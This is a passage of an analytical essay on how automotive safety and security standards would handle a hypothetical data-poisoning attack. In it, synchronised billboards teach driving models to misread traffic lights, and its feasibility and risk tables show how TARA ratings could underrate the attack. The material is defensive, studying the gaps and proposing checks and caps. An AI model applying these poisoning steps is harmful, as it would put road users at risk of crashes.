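Suppose a carmaker starts a service in a new town, where its cars misread the unfamiliar traffic lights. An electronic billboard beside one light changes its picture whenever the light changes, as in the simulator experiment by Patel and colleagues. The table shows how each standard would probably treat the cars' recordings. Much of the standards' text is not public, so the entries are judgements based on the definitions and published accounts.

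| | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the billboard first | Safety engineers who review events from the road | Data engineers and labellers | Nobody, unless a colleague reports it |
| Their question | What made the car misread the light? | Does the recording fill a gap, and is its label correct? | Is this information relevant to one of our components? |
| Likely answer | The unfamiliar lamp | Yes to both | Depends on what the colleague reports |
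| Where they record it | Analysis of triggering conditions | Documentation of the dataset | List of cybersecurity events |
| Who could pass it on | An engineer who notices the picture | A labeller or analyst who notices the pattern | Security staff, who can alert the other teams |

The safety engineers' answer would be correct, because the lamp did cause the misreading and the billboard had no effect on the model at that stage. The data engineers would be right too, and each team could do its job properly without having a reason to contact security staff.

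After the update, the attacker changes the pictures and the cars start to misread that light again. Safety engineers see the new events first, and this time the billboard is the triggering condition. They might blank out the billboard in a recording and find that the model then reads the light correctly. This test would show them the model's fault but not its cause, and they might simply retrain it on pictures of other billboards.

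Security staff have grounds to step in at this point, but someone has to notify them first. ISO/SAE 21434 defines a cybersecurity incident as a situation in the field that "can involve vulnerability exploitation", which is a low threshold. A fault that appears at one junction immediately after an update, and depends on one object, could meet it.

ISO/SAE 21434 requires a company to identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity, and to set up and maintain channels for exchanging relevant information with them. The notes give functional safety, privacy and information technology security as examples, and suggest that teams exchange information on hazards and threats. SOTIF is not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive. This requirement is the nearest thing in the public text to the handover that published accounts of ISO 21448 lack. It leaves open what staff should send through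 the channels, so a maker could satisfy an auditor with a monthly meeting that never covers staged scenes.

### Rating the attack

Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is the method security staff use to decide how seriously to take an attack. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes its steps. Analysts identify what is worth protecting, the harm that could follow and the paths an attacker could take to cause it. They rate the impact on road users from negligible to severe in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), and the feasibility of each path from very low to high. Together these give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the maker then avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk.

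A model that mistakes a red light for green could kill someone, so the safety impact of the billboard attack is severe. The attack's feasibility is harder to rate. An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods for rating feasibility, and they give different results for an attack like this one.

#### Distance from the target

The simplest method rates an attack by how remotely someone can carry it out: high for an attack over a network, medium for one from an adjacent network, low for local access and very low for physical access. A billboard fits none of these well, because the attacker never touches the car but has to build something beside the road. An analyst who classes it as physical will give it a very low rating, regardless of how cheap the attack is or how poorly the carmaker checks its data.

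A method that borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used way to rate software flaws, has the same limit. It multiplies four factors:

E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U

V stands for the attack vector, C for complexity, P for the privileges an attacker needs and U for user involvement. A physical attack has V = 0.20, and the product of the other three cannot exceed about 0.556. The score E is therefore at most 0.91, and the method rates everything up to 1.05 as very low. Breier and Hou observe that both methods are designed in a way that rates every attack needing physical access as very low.

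A very low feasibility rating has similar consequences for a billboard attack as for attacks on chips and debugging ports. In the standard's example matrix, very low feasibility gives a risk value of 2 if the impact is severe and 1 if it is major or moderate. For threats with a risk value of 1, ISO/SAE 21434 lets the maker skip the clauses on product development and validation and part of the one on design concepts. An analyst who gives the billboard attack that rating and considers the harm from a misread light major rather than severe could therefore skip that work.

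#### Effort

The third method adds up points for the elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment an attack requires. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. An attack that takes up to a month gets 4 points for elapsed time, while one that takes up to six months gets 17.

*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes how to apply the method to an attack with several steps. Analysts score each step on the five factors, and the hardest step determines the rating of the whole path. The table applies this approach to the billboards and assumes several of them, because Patel and colleagues tested no fewer than three baited lights. Every score is a judgement, and another analyst could defend different ones.

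| What the attacker must do | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain billboards beside several traffic lights | 4 (a month) | 0 (layman) | 0 (public) | 1 (easy) | 0 (standard) | 5, high |
| Keep the pictures in step with the lights | 4 (a month) | 3 (proficient) | 0 (public) | 4 (moderate) | 4 (specialised) | 15, medium |
| Continue until enough recordings reach the training set | 17 (six months) | 3 (proficient) | 3 (restricted) | 4 (moderate) | 0 (standard) | 27, very low |
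| Change the pictures after the update | 0 (a day) | 0 (layman) | 0 (public) | 1 (easy) | 0 (standard) | 1, high |

The hardest step is getting enough recordings into the training set. That step makes the feasibility of the whole attack very low, and the risk value is 2.

That result depends almost entirely on the six-month collection period. If the maker gathers its data for the new town within one month, the total for that step falls from 27 to 14. Synchronizing the pictures with the lights, at 15 points, is then the hardest step, and the path rates as medium. The risk value doubles to 4, although the attacker has done nothing differently. Another reasonable approach is to add the highest score for each factor across the whole path, which gives 31 points for the slow collection and 18 for the quick one, and leads to the same two ratings.

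A maker that rushes to collect data in a new town thus makes this attack easier. A TARA can show this, and also how much a defence reduces the risk. If the maker caps the recordings it accepts from each place, an attacker needs more billboards in more places, so an analyst might change the window of opportunity rating from moderate to difficult. In the one-month case, the step then totals 20 points, the path's feasibility is rated low and the risk value falls to 3.

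#### Limits of the points

Breier and Hou cite industry authors who found that the points method often gives inconsistent and unrealistic results. Those authors singled out the window of opportunity, a factor that analysts interpret very differently. Breier and Hou also cite researchers who studied machine-learning models in automated driving and concluded that a single value cannot express an attacker's effort.

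Another problem is that making an attack work for the first time takes much more effort than copying it. Smart card evaluators score the two efforts separately, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not. A billboard attacker could reuse some of the work in the published simulator study, though nobody has shown that the method works on a real road.

Breier and Hou propose that hardware analysts should not assume a component resists attack until there is evidence that it does, and the same rule would suit training data. In the billboard case, an analyst could then not assume that the maker's selection, labelling and release tests would keep the recordings out. The maker would have to test this by putting some staged recordings through its own pipeline. Until then, the cautious score for getting them into the training set would be a good deal lower than 27.

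If the maker retains the risk because of an assumption, it records the reasoning as a cybersecurity claim, which it can then monitor. An example would be "Nobody could keep billboards in step with our traffic lights for six months," which somebody could check against the fleet's recordings.

*Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) describes two forthcoming follow-up documents. The first will give further guidance on cybersecurity assurance levels, which scale the rigour of security work, and on targeted attack feasibility, the rating a maker aims for after adding defences. The second will cover verification and validation. In October 2026 Breier and Hou still described the first as under publication. Target ratings could help a maker specify how strong a cap on recordings should be. Assurance levels might weaken the case for one, because they depend on the impact and the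 attack vector. In the existing example, a physical attack gets the lowest level for its impact, so billboards would again receive the least attention.

### Documents that connect safety and security

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives safety engineers and security staff some shared guidance on automated driving at levels 3 and 4 of the six-level scale, where the car drives without constant supervision. Its foreword lists "connections to cybersecurity concerns" among the main changes from an earlier report. Only buyers can read the text on field monitoring and cybersecurity monitoring, but the public definition of an automated driving system allows for elements outside the vehicle, so it is broader than ISO/SAE 21434's definition of an item.

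*New ISO/TS 5083 Safety Standard Highlights Linkage between Cybersecurity and Functional Safety*, by the security company PlaxidityX, describes some of the paid text of ISO/TS 5083. According to the company, the maker must coordinate cybersecurity monitoring with field monitoring and consider TARA results when defining acceptable risk. PlaxidityX sells products for this purpose, so it has an interest in a strict reading. If its account is right, ISO/TS 5083 brings the two teams closer than the other documents do.

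Coordinated monitoring would help most with attacks that produce an alert. PlaxidityX describes software in the car that reports anomalies, such as manipulated sensor data or unauthorised steering commands, and a central system that compares them with safety data from the whole fleet. A billboard produces no alert, since the camera works and nobody has sent the car an unauthorised command. ISO/TS 5083 also leaves out many cars. It doesn't cover Tesla's supervised driving software, which is below level 3, and it exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when ISO published it, which probably includes much of Waymo's software.

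#### A joint analysis of sensor attacks

In *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021), Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues from Mitsubishi Electric and other Japanese institutions added sensor attacks to the SOTIF process. They argued that the safety standard left security aside and that the security standard did not address specific threats such as sensor attacks, so nobody had dealt with the safety of a car under such an attack.

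They used system-theoretic process analysis, one of the four methods that Abbaspour and colleagues compare for datasets. For a car with automatic emergency braking, they defined five safety constraints, such as braking in time when an object is close ahead. They found 21 control actions that could violate the constraints and turned these into 15 hazard scenarios. They then sorted published attacks on radar, cameras and lidar into 11 types and linked each type to the hazards it could cause, which gave 102 attack scenarios. In one, a printed pattern prevents the camera from detecting a pedestrian.

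In a simulator, a car that relied on radar alone detected a pedestrian too late and hit them when an attacker jammed the radar. With a camera added, the car stopped. Requiring two out of two sensor readings to agree before the car accepted an object as real led to fewer crashes than requiring nine out of twelve, though the car sometimes braked too early. Safety engineers could use these results without knowing whether interference or an attacker had caused the radar to fail.

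Every attack in the study acts on a car while it is driving. To cover the billboard, analysts would have to include the data loop in their model of the system, with data from passing cars as one input to training. They could then link hazards such as a missed red light to an outsider controlling part of the scene while the maker collects data. The method seems able to do this, and Shimizu and colleagues at least show that a safety analysis can include attackers without becoming unmanageable.

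### Rules that name data poisoning

The draft European standard prEN 18282 went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. It includes training data among the things to secure, so it applies beyond the vehicle. The draft has measures against data poisoning and a section on testing a system's resistance to it. Its scope covers attacks "trying to manipulate the training dataset", which describes the attacker's aim and so includes attackers who never touch a file.

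The draft supports the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which has two rules that look relevant to a data loop. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning. Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, where biased outputs might influence later inputs. The feedback rule fits a maker that uses a model's own answers as labels. It fits the billboard badly because the billboard is not an output of the system, and because a car whose weights change only with software updates may not count as a system that continues to learn.

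Neither rule applies directly to cars. Article 2(2) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts products covered by certain existing laws from almost all of its requirements, including Article 15. Those laws include the EU's type-approval regulation for motor vehicles and its General Safety Regulation. The Act instead amends both regulations so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts new rules on AI safety components in vehicles. The Commission's 2022 rules on automated driving systems are based on the General Safety Regulation, so a future revision of them could make measures against poisoning binding for carmakers. Until that happens, the AI Act does not require carmakers to take such measures.

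A maker may still use prEN 18282 voluntarily, since the draft allows for systems outside the high-risk category. If a measure is not reasonably attainable, the draft lets the provider choose an alternative and justify it in the documentation. A carmaker might need that flexibility because it cannot verify the origin of everything its customers' cars pass.

### Whether to check for a deliberate cause

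A maker could hold that the existing standards are enough, provided that the safety and security teams talk to each other, or that someone should check field data for deliberate causes before the maker trains on it. There is hardly any published argument on this exact choice, so the case for each position has to come from the documents and experiments.

Relying on communication between the teams spares engineers from learning a new procedure and does not delay any recordings. ISO/SAE 21434 already requires channels for it, and PlaxidityX's account of ISO/TS 5083 suggests that coordination is becoming normal for highly automated cars. Since nobody has reported a poisoned driving model on the road, a maker can also reasonably argue that its money is better spent on known hazards.

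The weakness of a channel is that it carries only what people decide to send. In the billboard example, the engineers, the labellers and the data team had no reason to be suspicious until after the update, and by then every car in the fleet had the faulty model.

Checking first would deal with that, but the cost could be high, because genuine rare hazards often look staged. A sofa on a motorway, a person in a dinosaur costume or a lorry carrying traffic lights is exactly what a suspicious reviewer would pick out, and also what the maker most needs to learn from. An illustrative batch of 10,000 recordings shows the scale of the problem:

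| Type of recording | Number | Share the check flags | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Genuine rare hazard | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| Other | 9,480 | 1% | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 211 |

Only about 8% of the flagged recordings are staged. If the maker discards everything the check flags, it removes 16 of the 20 staged recordings but also loses a fifth of its rare hazards, which may make the next model less safe. Sorting the 211 recordings by hand at ten minutes each would take about 35 hours per batch. That is feasible, but a reviewer often cannot tell from a ten-second clip what anyone intended.

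The maker can still keep the flagged recordings for safety analysis and testing, and hold them back only from training until someone has examined them. If a hazard is urgent, the maker can often use a countermeasure other than retraining in the meantime.

The billboard would be just as dangerous in training if an advertiser had produced the pattern by accident. A check for objects that predict the label but should have no influence on it would catch both cases. It would not flag the sofa unless sofas always appeared with one label. In either case, the remedy is to retrain on recordings in which the pattern does not hold. Engineers can do this without knowing anyone's motives, but the check will miss any cue they don't think to test.

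The intent behind a scene matters later, when security staff decide whether to watch the place, inform the police or warn other makers whose cars use the same road. ISO/SAE 21434 requires a company to define when it must, may or must not share security information, inside or outside the organisation. These rules could sensibly cover patterns that the data team cannot explain.

This version of the check takes little enough work that the standards could require it. ISO has also listed ISO/TS 5083 for revision since December 2025, so all three safety documents are open to change. The check fits most naturally in ISO/PAS 8800, because its dataset analysis happens before training. ISO/SAE 21434 would need only a line adding the data team to the disciplines that security staff have to talk to.
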